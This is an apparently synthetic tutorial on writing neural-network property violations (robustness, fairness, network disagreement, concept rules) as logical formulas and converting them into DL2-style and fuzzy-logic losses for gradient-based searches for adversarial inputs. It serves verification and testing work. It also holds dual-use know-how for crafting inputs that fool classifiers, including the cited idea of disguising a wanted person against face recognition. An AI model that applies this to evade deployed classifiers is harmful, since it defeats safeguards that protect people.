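# Turning adversarial constraints into differentiable losses to search for inputs that violate a property

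## The search problem and how a violation is written as a formula

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features of an input, and assigns the input one of a fixed set of labels. The features can be the pixel values of an image or the entries in a loan application, such as the amount, interest rate and term. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. Many networks then convert the logits to probabilities, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the label.

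A classifier small enough to work out by hand will serve as the running example. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, and three classes, A, B and C, with these logits:

```
zA = 2·x1 + 0.3
zB = 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 1
zC = 0.5
```

At the input x0 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the logits are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5, so the label of x0 is A.

A property states what a network should do for all inputs of some kind. The best-known property is robustness, which requires that a small change to an input not change the network's output much. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace interest in robustness to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that altering an image's pixels imperceptibly could change the decisions of even very accurate networks. Such altered images are adversarial examples, meaning misclassified inputs that are close to correctly classified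 ones.

Defining "close" requires a measure of distance. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a stated distance of a given input, and its shape depends on the measure. Changing x0 to (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) lowers one feature by 0.1 and raises another by 0.1. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change in any single feature, so the distance is 0.1. The ℓ1 norm adds the sizes of the changes and gives 0.2, while the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, gives about 0.14. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around x0 is a cube in which every feature runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

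To find a bad input inside such a ball, most testers follow a gradient. The gradient of a function at a point lists how fast the function rises as each feature increases. For zB it is (0, 2, 2), so the first feature has no effect, and raising either of the others by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02. Gradient descent reduces a quantity by taking many small steps against its gradient. These steps can leave the ball, so projected gradient descent (PGD) follows each one with a projection, a move to the nearest point of the allowed set. In a cube, the projection clips each feature to its limits. If a step takes a feature from 0.5 to 0.63 and the limit is 0.6, the projection puts it at 0.6. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) credits the method to Madry and colleagues (2018) and applies it during training to find the inputs near each data point that most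 violate a logical constraint.

PGD works by minimizing a quantity. When the goal is a wrong label inside a ball, testers can write that quantity directly. When the goal has more parts, such as a wrong label, a fixed region and a plausible loan, it is safer to state it as a logical formula first and compute the quantity from the formula.

### From a property to its violation

Cordeiro and colleagues give the usual shape of a property: for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)). Here f is the network, P describes the inputs that the property covers, and Q is the demand on the output. A counterexample is an input that satisfies

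```
P(x)  and  not Q(f(x))
```

and a tester searches for exactly this. The condition on the input stays as it was; only the demand on the output flips. It is easy to slip here and write "if P(x) then not Q(f(x))", which looks like the opposite of the property and is not. Every input outside P makes that sentence true, so a search for it could stop at once on an image of static, far from the image under test.

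This step also applies to properties that don't involve small perturbations, such as Property 3 of ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in neural network verification. The ACAS Xu network takes five measurements of an approaching aircraft and outputs one of five advisories. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft being advised. The violation formula keeps the intervals on the five measurements that describe this situation and adds the condition that the advisory is "clear of conflict".

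The exact wording of Q matters as much as the negation, because a search for violations of one robustness property can miss violations of another. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness as the output changing by at most δ for any input within distance ε of the given one, whereas someone testing a classifier usually cares whether the label changes. In the running example, moving from x0 to (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) changes the logits from (1.3, 1.0, 0.5) to (1.1, 1.2, 0.5). No logit changes by more than 0.2, so under the ℓ∞ norm a property with δ = 0.25 still holds for this input, even though the label changes from A to B.

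Some tools leave the negation to the user. Verifiers are programs that try to prove that no violating input exists, or else return one. They mostly read their queries in a language called VNN-LIB, and Cordeiro and colleagues list as one of its faults that users must negate a "for every input" property by hand before encoding it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which defines version 2.0 of the language, keeps the same form of query. The solver receives a formula and either returns input values that make it true or reports that there are none.

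*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) sets up the search slightly differently. It restricts the search to the region that P describes and looks for the input there that violates the requirement most. P is then no longer needed in the formula. Both formulations have the same solutions, and the choice between them is practical.

Testers usually add conditions that are not part of the property. They may want the lower half of an image left unchanged, a particular wrong label, or a loan application that a bank could really receive. These conditions limit the search to violations that the tester would find useful or believable, and they are joined to the rest of the formula with "and".

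### The formula language

Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, present a system for training and querying networks with logical constraints, and most later work on constraint losses uses its language or something close to it. The smallest formula is a comparison between two terms, in one of four forms:

```
t = t'      t ≤ t'      t ≠ t'      t < t'
```

Larger formulas join smaller ones with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A term can be a constant, a feature, a logit, a distance between two inputs, a neuron's activation, or any other real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning it has a gradient at all but exceptional points. *CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same language for a tool that searches for test inputs by gradient descent.

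The language has no way to write "for every input" or "there exists an input". It needs neither, because negating the property turns "for every input" into "there exists an input", and the search looks for that input. Formulas can still use "for every class" and "for some class", since a network has finitely many classes and these phrases abbreviate a chain of "and" and a chain of "or", respectively.

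"Not" is also a convenience, which the grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 omits because any negation can be pushed inwards until it disappears: "not (t ≤ t')" becomes "t' < t", and the negation of an "and" becomes an "or" of negations. In the running example, the requirement that an input keep label A is "zB < zA and zC < zA", and its negation is "zB ≥ zA or zC ≥ zA". Negating a strict inequality therefore counts ties as violations, and at a tie the label depends on how the software breaks it. The formulas below use > instead of ≥, as testers do when they want an unambiguous change of label.

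A label is a poor term for this language because it is a class number that stays constant across a whole region of inputs and then jumps. It is differentiable almost everywhere, but its gradient is zero wherever it exists and so gives the search no direction. The formulas that follow therefore use logits.

### Conditions on the label

In these formulas x is the candidate input, x0 the given one, y the original label, and z_i(x) the logit of class i at x. To require a chosen label t, one requires its logit to beat every other:

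```
for every class i ≠ t:   z_i(x) < z_t(x)
```

With ten classes, this takes nine comparisons. Fischer and colleagues let the user write them as a single statement about the class. They define this shorthand in terms of probabilities but implement it with logits to prevent numerical problems.

If any label but the original will do, one rival is enough, and the "and" becomes an "or":

```
for some class i ≠ y:   z_i(x) > z_y(x)
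```

Nagisetty and colleagues write the same condition as argmax(M(x)) ≠ argmax(M(x0)), where M is the network and argmax picks the class with the largest score. Apart from ties, the same inputs satisfy both versions. Their version compares two labels, while the version in logits compares quantities that vary smoothly, and the two lead to very different losses. Neither version uses the true label, so a tester who calls the result an adversarial example assumes that the network was right about x0 and that an input so close to x0 still belongs to the same class.

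Conditions on confidence make the requirement stricter. Several of the query templates that Fischer and colleagues use to evaluate DL2 require the new class to have probability above 0.8 and the original class to have probability below 0.1. With softmax probabilities, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the new class's logit must exceed the original's by more than ln 8, about 2.1. In the running example, no input within 0.1 of x0 comes close to that margin.

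Nagisetty and colleagues also define what they call a disguised adversarial example, in which the original label must come second. They have in mind a handwritten 1 that the network reads as a 7 with 1 as the runner-up, or a wanted person whose disguise pushes the right name from first place to second in an airport's face recognition system. Their description is clear, but the formula they print sets a greater-than sign between the winning label, argmax(M(x)), and another class, where it should compare scores. Nor does it help to read the left-hand side as the winner's score. The winner beats every other class by definition, so the condition would hold for any misclassified input and would place the original label nowhere in particular. The original label's own logit has to stand in the comparison:

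```
for some class j ≠ y:   z_j(x) > z_y(x)
                        and for every class i other than y and j:   z_y(x) > z_i(x)
```

The formula requires exactly one class to have a higher logit than y and all the others to have a lower one. For k classes it contains (k − 1)² comparisons, which is 81 for ten classes and close to a million for a thousand. The running example needs four, "(zB > zA and zA > zC) or (zC > zA and zA > zB)". The input (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) satisfies the formula because its logits rank B first, A second and C last.

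Nagisetty and colleagues add no norm-ball constraint to this condition. They argue that x is still in some sense similar to x0 because the network ranks the original label so high. This similarity depends entirely on the output of the network under test, so an image of noise can satisfy the formula as long as its second-largest logit is that of y. A tester who wants a recognisable 1 must add a separate constraint to keep x close to x0.

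### Conditions on the input

The norm ball is the commonest of these. Under the ℓ∞ norm with radius ε it is the single comparison ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, or equivalently one condition for each feature:

```
for every feature i:   |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε
```

A formula can also set a minimum distance, which changes the region of allowed inputs from a ball to a shell. Keeping each feature in a valid range, such as 0 to 1 for pixel values, takes two comparisons per feature.

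Region equality keeps chosen features at their original values. With R as the set of features that may not change, it reads:

```
for every feature r in R:   x_r = x0_r
```

Nagisetty and colleagues use it to attack a classifier of offensive tweets. They first mark the named entities in the tweet (people, places), reasoning that swapping a name often leaves grammar and meaning intact. An encoder then turns the tweet into a fixed-length list of numbers, and R holds the positions that do not belong to a name. The equality therefore constrains the encoded numbers rather than the words, and a decoder must turn the result back into text.

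Some changes look slight to a person and are large in every norm. Rotate a photograph of a roadblock by a few degrees and many pixels take on quite different values, although the picture shows the same roadblock. Nagisetty and colleagues cover such cases with a bound on spatial distortion:

```
L_flow(x, x0) ≤ δ   and   for some class i ≠ y:   z_i(x) > z_y(x)
```

The term L_flow, which they take over from Xiao and colleagues (2018), measures how much local distortion arises when pixels move from their places in x0 to new places in x. In form this is the norm-ball formula with another distance in it. (They write the label half with argmax, as before.)

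Fairness fits the same mould. Under individual fairness, a model should treat similar people similarly, and a violation is a pair of similar people with different labels. The work lies in the distance. In the version that Nagisetty and colleagues use, classifiers trained to predict protected attributes identify the directions in feature space that carry information about them, and the distance ignores movement along those directions:

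```
‖(I − Π)(x − x0)‖² ≤ δ   and   for some class i ≠ y:   z_i(x) > z_y(x)
```

Π projects a vector onto the sensitive directions and I leaves it unchanged, so I − Π removes the sensitive part of the difference between two applicants. Applicants who differ only along the sensitive directions are therefore at distance zero. The formula in their appendix omits the bound "≤ δ", which appears in the loss they derive from it. It also applies the projection to one person's features instead of to the difference, which, read literally, would make the distance from most people to themselves positive.

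Tables of business or network data bring a kind of condition that images rarely need. An image with slightly altered pixels is still an image, but a row of a table with slightly altered entries may describe something that cannot exist. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, study a set of loan applications in which the monthly instalment I, the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T obey

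```
I = L·R·(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)
```

For a loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months, the instalment is about 332. If an attacker lowers the amount to 9,000 and changes nothing else, the resulting row cannot describe a real loan, because the instalment would be about 299. The formula must therefore include the equation linking amount, rate, term and instalment, as well as the condition on the label.

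Simonetto and colleagues found 10 such relations between features in the loan data, 7 of them non-linear, along with 94 limits on single features and 19 features that an attacker cannot change. A set of network traffic records had 360 relations. A simpler example comes from a set of web addresses, where the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. Simonetto and colleagues write these relations in a grammar that has "and", "or", the usual comparisons and the four operations of arithmetic. A condition can also refer to a feature's original value or restrict a feature to a list of permitted values, which suits columns that hold categories. The relations must be known before a search can enforce them, and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes a procedure for learning them from data when nobody has written them down.

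### Conditions on two networks

A tester who has retrained or compressed a network may want an input on which the old and new versions disagree. If the two labels are given in advance, the formula is just two chosen-label conditions on the same x, one for each network. DL2 has a query language for such searches, and one of the queries that Fischer and colleagues print runs as follows:

```
find i[28, 28]
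where i in [0, 1],
      class(NN1(i)) = 8,
      class(NN2(i)) = 9,
      i[0:9,:] = nine[0:9,:]
```

The first line declares the unknown, an image i of 28 by 28 pixels. Commas mean "and". Every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, NN1 must classify the image as an 8, and NN2 must classify it as a 9. The last line requires the top nine rows to equal those of a given image of a 9. Written as ordinary comparisons, the two class conditions alone become 18 comparisons, nine for each network.

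If any disagreement between the two networks' labels counts as a violation, the formula needs an "or" over all ordered pairs of different labels, which is 90 pairs for ten classes. Disagreement can also be defined on the networks' outputs instead of their labels. Two networks are equivalent within ε if their outputs on the same input never differ by more than ε, so a violation is an input where some output differs by more than ε.

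Seven of the 18 query templates in the evaluation of DL2 search for an input on which two networks disagree. In one of them, the unknown is the input of a generator, a network trained to produce images, and both classifiers classify the generated image. If the generator is good, the formula needs no separate condition to keep the image plausible. Support for such queries came later in verifiers. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network, so users had to merge two models into one file to compare them. Roy and colleagues' version lets a query declare several networks and constrain the values in their hidden layers.

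### Properties over learned concepts

All the conditions so far concern things that the network takes in or puts out, or single neurons. People's own rules about images use other words. A red octagon by the road is a stop sign, but a traffic sign classifier has no output for "red" or "octagonal". Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose to add such outputs to a finished network. For each concept one collects a small set of labelled images and trains a linear classifier on the activations of a hidden layer, leaving the network's own weights as they are. The rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" then has an ordinary violation formula. In comparisons, with s for the new concept outputs and θ for their thresholds, it is:

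```
s_red(x) > θ_red   and   s_octagonal(x) > θ_octagonal
and   for some class i ≠ stop:   z_i(x) > z_stop(x)
```

This search is useful because an input it finds should expose an error in reasoning, where the network detects both the colour and the shape but still doesn't predict the sign. A standard attack might instead cause a wrong label by making the sign look less red to the network, which is a different fault.

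Nobody has yet shown that this works. Dankworth and Schwalbe's short position paper names datasets, models and attacks for a future evaluation but reports no experiments. It does prove that the wrong outputs that violate the rule are a subset of those that count for a standard attack, which follows from adding conditions with "and". Dankworth and Schwalbe present this as a smaller search space, but the candidates are still all the images near the given one, and fewer of them are targets, which on its face makes the search harder. A hit also may not be a real violation, since the added classifiers make mistakes too. As Dankworth and Schwalbe note, the formula can come true because the altered sign has turned grey and the detector for "red" still classifies it as red.

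### The running example as a formula

The property to test on the small classifier is that every input with each feature within 0.1 of x0 has label A. The tester adds one condition, that the third feature stays as it is. The violation formula is then:

```
|x1 − 0.5| ≤ 0.1   and   |x2 − 0.5| ≤ 0.1   and   |x3 − 0.5| ≤ 0.1
and   x3 = 0.5
and   (zB > zA   or   zC > zA)
```

The region equality makes the third bound redundant, but keeping it does no harm. The point x0 satisfies every line of the formula except the last, because zA exceeds zB by 0.3 and zC by 0.8 there.

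This example is simple enough to solve directly. C never has the highest logit, because zC is always 0.5 and zA is at least 1.1 everywhere in the ball. With x3 at 0.5, zB equals 2·x2, so zB exceeds zA exactly when x2 − x1 is greater than 0.15. The input (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) has a difference of 0.2, which gives zA = 1.1 and zB = 1.2. It lies at a corner of the permitted square for x1 and x2. The solutions form a triangle at that corner with 1/32 of the square's area, so random guessing in the square would need about 32 tries on average. Random guessing over all three features would practically never succeed, because it would have to hit x3 = 0.5 exactly.

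The tester's extra condition can exclude real violations. Without it, B beats A whenever x2 + x3 − x1 is greater than 0.65, and about 7 per cent of the cube violates the property. If the radius shrinks from 0.1 to 0.06, x2 − x1 cannot exceed 0.12, so the formula above has no solution. The property is still false at that radius, because B beats A at the input (0.44, 0.56, 0.56), where zA = 1.18 and zB = 1.24.

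## Translating the formula into a loss, rule by rule

A violation formula is either true or false at any input, so a gradient search has nothing to reduce. A constraint loss replaces the formula with a number that is never negative and equals zero exactly when the formula holds. DL2, a system Fischer and colleagues built, computes this number by turning each comparison into a loss, then combining these losses by arithmetic wherever the formula has an "and" or an "or". It uses terms such as logits and distances unchanged.

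### DL2's rules

```
L(t ≤ t')     =  max(t − t', 0)
L(t ≠ t')     =  ξ · [t = t']
L(t = t')     =  L(t ≤ t' and t' ≤ t)
L(t < t')     =  L(t ≤ t' and t ≠ t')
L(φ and ψ)    =  L(φ) + L(ψ)
L(φ or ψ)     =  L(φ) · L(ψ)
```

The constraint "t is at most t'" becomes a hinge, which is zero when the constraint holds and otherwise equals t − t'. Fischer and colleagues point out that other functions would also work. For example, the square of the hinge is zero for the same values of t and t'.

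The equality t = t' becomes two hinges, one for each direction. At most one of them can be positive, so their sum is |t − t'|. Nagisetty and colleagues' loss for attacking the tweet classifier contains this pair for every encoded number that has to keep its value.

The loss for "not equal" is ξ·[t = t'], where ξ is a positive constant that the user chooses and the bracket is 1 when the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. Fischer and colleagues call this rule canonical, and no continuous loss can replace it exactly. If a continuous loss were zero whenever t and t' differ, it would also have to be zero when they are equal, where "t ≠ t'" is false. An exact loss for "not equal" therefore has to jump, and a jump has no slope for a search to follow. Strict "less than" has the same jump, because DL2 treats it as "at most" together with "not equal".

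"Not" has no arithmetic of its own. DL2 first removes it by pushing it inwards, and the full list of rewritings is:

```
not (t ≤ t')     becomes   t' < t
not (t < t')     becomes   t' ≤ t
not (t = t')     becomes   t ≠ t'
not (t ≠ t')     becomes   t = t'
not (φ and ψ)    becomes   (not φ) or (not ψ)
not (φ or ψ)     becomes   (not φ) and (not ψ)
not (not φ)      becomes   φ
```

Rewriting "not φ" in terms of its comparisons takes more work than computing its loss directly from L(φ), the loss of φ, but it keeps the sizes of the differences, which the search needs. L(φ) is zero at every input where φ holds, whether narrowly or by a wide margin. Any function of L(φ) would therefore give all these inputs the same value, so it could not guide the search toward the ones closest to making φ false.

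Applied to the running example, the rules give this loss:

```
L(x) =  max(|x1 − 0.5| − 0.1, 0) + max(|x2 − 0.5| − 0.1, 0) + max(|x3 − 0.5| − 0.1, 0)
     +  |x3 − 0.5|
     +  (max(zA − zB, 0) + ξ·[zA = zB]) · (max(zA − zC, 0) + ξ·[zA = zC])
```

At x0 the first two lines are zero, and the last is 0.3 times 0.8, so the loss is 0.24. At the input (0.35, 0.5, 0.52) the logits are 1.0, 1.04 and 0.5. The label is B, which makes the last line zero, but the first feature lies 0.05 outside the ball and the third has moved by 0.02, so the loss is 0.07. At (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) every line is zero, and this input violates the property.

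### Why the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds

Fischer and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that L(φ) = 0 if and only if φ is satisfied. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, and the same induction must also show that the loss is never negative.

The two basic comparisons are t ≤ t' and t ≠ t'. The first becomes the hinge max(t − t', 0), which is never negative and is zero exactly when t ≤ t'. The second becomes ξ·[t = t'], where ξ is positive, so the loss is zero when t and t' differ and ξ when they are equal.

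Now suppose both claims hold for φ and ψ. The sum L(φ) + L(ψ) is non-negative, and it is zero exactly when both losses are zero, which means that φ and ψ both hold. The product L(φ) · L(ψ) is also non-negative, and it is zero exactly when at least one of the losses is zero, which means that φ or ψ holds. Equality and strict "less than" are conjunctions of the basic comparisons, so the argument for "and" covers them. Each step that rewrites a "not" preserves the formula's meaning and moves the "not" onto a smaller part of the formula, so the process ends with a formula that the other cases cover.

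The rule for "and" adds losses, so it would fail without the hinge. If "t ≤ t'" became the plain difference t − t', a condition that held by 0.2 would cancel one that failed by 0.2, and the sum would be zero even though one condition was false. The loss for equality would always be zero, because (t − t') + (t' − t) = 0.

The theorem gives meaning only to a loss of exactly zero. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, call this extremal adequacy and consider it of little use, because in practice a loss never reaches exactly zero. They are writing about training, where the loss depends on the network's weights and has to come down across a whole dataset. A search over inputs can reach exactly zero. In the running example, the violations fill a small triangle, and once x3 is fixed, a gradient step can land inside it, where the loss is zero. The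 objection does apply to a condition such as x3 = 0.5 when the search has to reach it by steps of fixed size. It also applies to reading a loss of 0.001 as "nearly a violation".

### A norm can hide an "and"

Two formulas with the same meaning can have different losses. The two ways of writing an ℓ∞ ball, as one bound on the norm or feature by feature, show this most clearly. Suppose a candidate differs from x0 by (0.25, 0.2, 0.05) and the radius is 0.1:

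```
norm form:    max(0.25 − 0.1, 0)                        = 0.15    gradient (1, 0, 0)
split form:   (0.25 − 0.1) + (0.2 − 0.1) + 0            = 0.25    gradient (1, 1, 0)
```

Two features are outside the ball, but the norm form has a gradient only in the one furthest out. Gradient descent lowers that feature until it is no further out than the second, then alternates between them. The split form corrects both at once and leaves the third feature unchanged because it is already within its limit. In an image with several hundred pixels out of range, each step on the norm form corrects only the worst pixel, while each step on the split form corrects all of them.

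The difference arises because DL2 translates only the connectives written explicitly in the formula. A norm is a term, so DL2 leaves it unchanged, and the ℓ∞ norm contains a maximum. The norm form is therefore the same as the split form with the hinges joined by a maximum instead of a sum. Writing out the comparisons makes the "and" explicit, so DL2 applies the sum rule to it. An ℓ2 ball doesn't need to be split, because the gradient of straight-line distance points along the whole shift. Here that gradient is about (0.77, 0.62, 0.15).

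A drawback of the split form is that the weight of the ball constraint relative to the label condition depends on the number of pixels. If all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image lie 0.01 outside their limits, the split form adds up to 7.84, while the norm form stays at 0.01.

### Product or minimum for "or"

Simonetto and colleagues translate their relations between table columns with a similar set of rules. They call the result a penalty:

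```
φ and ψ               penalty(φ) + penalty(ψ)
φ or ψ                min(penalty(φ), penalty(ψ))
t ≤ t'                max(0, t − t')
t < t'                max(0, t − t' + τ)
t = t'                |t − t'|
t in {v1, ..., vk}    min(|t − v1|, ..., |t − vk|)
```

For strict "less than", the penalty uses a tiny margin τ where DL2 uses an indicator, which keeps it continuous but makes it inexact in one direction. A zero penalty still implies that the condition holds, but an input that satisfies the condition by less than τ also receives a small penalty. This does little harm in testing, because it can miss a few borderline hits but cannot create a false one. The grammar also allows "not equal", but the table has no row for it. Rewriting it as "less than or greater than" gives max(0, τ − |t − t'|), which has a narrow bump where DL2 has a jump.

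The larger difference is the minimum for "or". For the condition "not A" in the running example, the two hinges at x0 are 0.3 and 0.8:

```
product:    0.3 · 0.8       = 0.24    gradient 0.8·(2, −2, −2) + 0.3·(2, 0, 0) = (2.2, −1.6, −1.6)
minimum:    min(0.3, 0.8)   = 0.3     gradient (2, −2, −2)
```

The gradient of the minimum depends only on the nearest rival, B. The gradient of the product depends on both rivals, and it multiplies each rival's gradient by the other's gap, so the nearer rival gets more weight. C can never win inside the ball, but lowering x1 to help C also helps B. The choice hardly matters here, because the version of PGD that Simonetto and colleagues adapt uses only the signs of the gradient, which are the same in both cases.

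With more classes, the product and its derivatives vary more widely in size. For a ten-class network, "any label but y" has nine factors. If every rival trails y by 0.1, the product is 0.1⁹ = 1e−9, and its derivative with respect to each gap is 1e−8. If every rival trails by 2, the product is 512 and the derivative is 256. The minimum is 0.1 in the first case and 2 in the second, with a slope of 1 in both. If a tester adds the product to other loss terms, no single weight suits both cases, because the label term may dominate the loss early in the search and become negligible near the end.

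With a hundred classes, the theorem can fail in single-precision arithmetic, because the product can round to zero even when none of its factors is zero. Ninety-nine factors of 0.1 multiply to 1e−99, but the smallest positive number single precision can represent is about 1e−45, so the computer stores zero. DL2 searches until the loss reaches zero or time runs out, so a direct implementation in single precision would stop and report success while y still scored higher than every other class.

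The minimum also has a weakness, because it depends only on the smallest gap. Suppose B trails A by 0.3 and no permitted change narrows that gap, while C trails A by 0.8 but could overtake it. The minimum stays at 0.3 until C's gap falls below 0.3, so the search has no gradient towards the only solution. The product falls as soon as C starts to close its gap.

The minimum is again the better choice when a variable must take one of several separate values. Suppose a loan must run for 36 or 60 months and the candidate has a term of t months. DL2 translates this "or" of two equalities into the loss |t − 36|·|t − 60|. Between 36 and 60, this loss peaks at 48 months, where the gradient is zero, and the magnitude of its slope rises to 24 near the permitted values. The minimum of the two distances has a slope of magnitude 1 throughout that range, except at a kink at 48.

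### Fuzzy logics

Logicians worked with graded truth long before neural networks needed losses. A fuzzy logic assigns each statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true) and defines "and" and "or" as operations on these degrees. A loss can be obtained by subtracting the degree of truth from 1. With a and b for degrees of truth, and u = 1 − a and v = 1 − b for the corresponding losses, three well-known logics read as follows:

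| Logic | "and" on truth | "or" on truth | "and" on losses | "or" on losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(u, v) | min(u, v) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(u + v, 1) | max(u + v − 1, 0) |
| Product | a·b | a + b − a·b | u + v − u·v | u·v |

The two right-hand columns show how close the rules above are to older ones. DL2's sum is the Łukasiewicz "and" without the cap at 1, and its product is the "or" of product logic. Simonetto and colleagues combine the same uncapped sum with Gödel's "or". The Yager family has an exponent r and equals Łukasiewicz at r = 1 and approaches Gödel as r grows.

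The cap causes trouble for a search. Fischer and colleagues demonstrate this on Probabilistic Soft Logic, a system by Kimmig and colleagues (2012) that uses the Łukasiewicz operations. Their formula requires two numbers between 0 and 1, x0 and x1, to both equal 1. Probabilistic Soft Logic translates it as max(x0 + x1 − 1, 0). Fischer and colleagues call this a loss, but it equals 1 at the solution, so it is a degree of truth that a search would have to raise. At the starting point (0.2, 0.2), the sum is below 1, so the expression and its gradient are both zero and the search cannot move. DL2 translates the formula as |x0 − 1| + |x1 − 1|, whose gradient at the same point is (−1, −1), so descent goes straight towards (1, 1).

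For two numbers, the flat region covers half of the square of possible starting points, and it grows quickly with the number of conditions. When n numbers must all equal 1, the Łukasiewicz "and" is above zero only if their shortfalls from 1 add up to less than 1. The region where this holds has volume 1/n!, so with ten conditions, only about one in 3.6 million random starting points has a usable gradient.

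Fuzzy logics also need to map comparisons between logits to values from 0 to 1. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* gives "r ≤ s" the truth value 1 − max((r − s)/(r + s), 0), or 0 if that is negative. At x0, "zA ≤ zB" has the value 1 − 0.3/2.3, or about 0.87, and "zA ≤ zC" has 1 − 0.8/1.8, or about 0.56. Both comparisons are false, but the Łukasiewicz "or" adds their values and caps the sum at 1. This makes "not A" completely true at x0 even though x0 has label A, so a search using this operation would stop before its first step.

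Nagisetty and colleagues write that their tool, CGDTest, maps the connectives to the Łukasiewicz operations, but the rules they print are all DL2's: the hinge, the indicator, the sum, the product and the rewriting of "not". The losses in their appendix follow the printed rules, so a programmer who reproduced CGDTest from the description instead would build a different tool, with the flat regions and false hits just described. Nagisetty and colleagues also claim that the loss rises with the number of violations, but the printed rules do not guarantee this. One condition that fails by 0.5 gives a larger loss than three that each fail by 0.1, and adding a false alternative with a hinge of 0.1 to an "or" divides its loss by ten.

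### Smooth minimum and maximum

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* gives up the rule that a loss cannot be negative. It translates "t ≤ t'" as the plain difference t − t', which is at most zero when the comparison holds and then also measures by how much. Since plain differences could cancel in a sum, "and" and "or" become smooth versions of the maximum and the minimum:

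```
u and v   =    (1/p) · log(e^(p·u) + e^(p·v))
u or v    =   −(1/p) · log(e^(−p·u) + e^(−p·v))
```

These functions are called log-sum-exp. The number p, called the hardness, sets how closely they follow the true maximum and minimum, which they reach as p goes to infinity. At any finite p, each operand gets a positive share of the gradient, and the shares add up to 1. For "not A" at x0 with p = 5, the value is about 0.284 and the gradient is about (2, −1.85, −1.85). B gets 92 per cent of the gradient and C gets 8 per cent. With nine rivals that all trail by 0.1, each would get a ninth of the gradient, whereas the product gives a derivative of 1e−8.

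Because of the smoothing, a search that stops once the value is at most zero can stop on an input that doesn't satisfy the formula. The paper proves that a formula is true exactly when its value is at most zero, but only for p = ∞, where the operations are the true minimum and maximum. At finite p, the "or" of two equal values is lower than either by (log 2)/p, which is 0.139 for p = 5. If B and C both trail A by 0.1, "not A" has the value 0.1 − 0.139 = −0.039, so it counts as true although A is still the label. With nine other labels, the offset is (log 9)/5, about 0.44, so all of them could trail A by 0.4 and the value would still be negative.

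The error has the opposite sign for "and". If region equality is written as two "at most" comparisons, its smooth value is 0.139 even when x3 is exactly 0.5, so the condition never appears to hold. A tester can use the smooth version to guide the search but needs the original formula to confirm that an input satisfies it.

A condition that already holds still contributes to the gradient. For the earlier shift of (0.25, 0.2, 0.05), the smooth "and" of the three bounds has the gradient (0.47, 0.36, 0.17), so descent also pulls the third feature towards x0, although that feature is already inside its limit. The paper presents this as an advantage in training, where an inner search looks for violations near inputs that currently satisfy the constraint, and its experiments are about training. The benefit is less clear in a search for a single input, because part of each step goes to conditions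 that already hold instead of those that don't.

Capucci and colleagues supply the theory behind these operations. They prove that, for formulas without "for every" or "there exists", the loss equals minus the logarithm of a degree of satisfaction that the logic defines independently. Every loss value therefore has a logical meaning, which they find missing in DL2. The result doesn't establish how small the loss must be for the ordinary true-or-false formula to hold, and the companion paper on training lists this among its limitations.

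### What no "and" can do at once

For mathematical reasons, none of these choices for "and" has every property one might want. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) encountered this problem in robotics, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. They use signal temporal logic (STL), which specifies how a system's signals should behave over time, for example that a robot should reach a place within ten seconds. An STL formula gets a score that is positive when the behaviour meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't, and a learning algorithm tries to raise that score. The traditional score for "and" is the minimum of the individual requirements' scores, so if two requirements fail equally badly, improving only one leaves the score unchanged.

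No operation is at once idempotent, associative and sensitive to every operand. An operation is idempotent if combining a value with itself returns that value, and associative if the placement of brackets in a longer combination doesn't change the result. It is sensitive to every operand if, when all operands are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the result. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this last property shadow-lifting.

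Their argument compares two triples of scores, where ε is a small positive number:

```
(1, 1, 1 + ε)        and        (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε)
```

If the operation is associative and idempotent, repeated values collapse into one, so the triples (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε) both reduce to the combination of 1 and 1 + ε and must have the same score. But the second triple has two improved operands and the first has only one, so an operation sensitive to every operand should score the second higher. Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that if the operation is smooth and ignores the order of its operands, each operand contributes exactly a third, and the scores are about 1 + ε/3 and 1 + 2ε/3. They present the conflict as a remark with this one example. Capucci and colleagues, among others, now call it a famous no-go result.

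Every logic must lack some desirable property, and each missing property has a practical effect. DL2 lacks idempotence, so stating a condition twice doubles its weight. In the running example, the redundant bound on x3 changes the loss but not the set of solutions. If x3 moves by 0.15, the equality contributes 0.15 to the loss and the bound adds 0.05, and the slope doubles beyond the edge of the ball. Repeating an alternative under "or" squares its loss, so 0.3 becomes 0.09. Quantitative Linear Logic also lacks idempotence, but a repetition shifts the value only by the fixed amount (log 2)/p. The minimum and maximum lack sensitivity, and the Łukasiewicz operations lack both idempotence and sensitivity.

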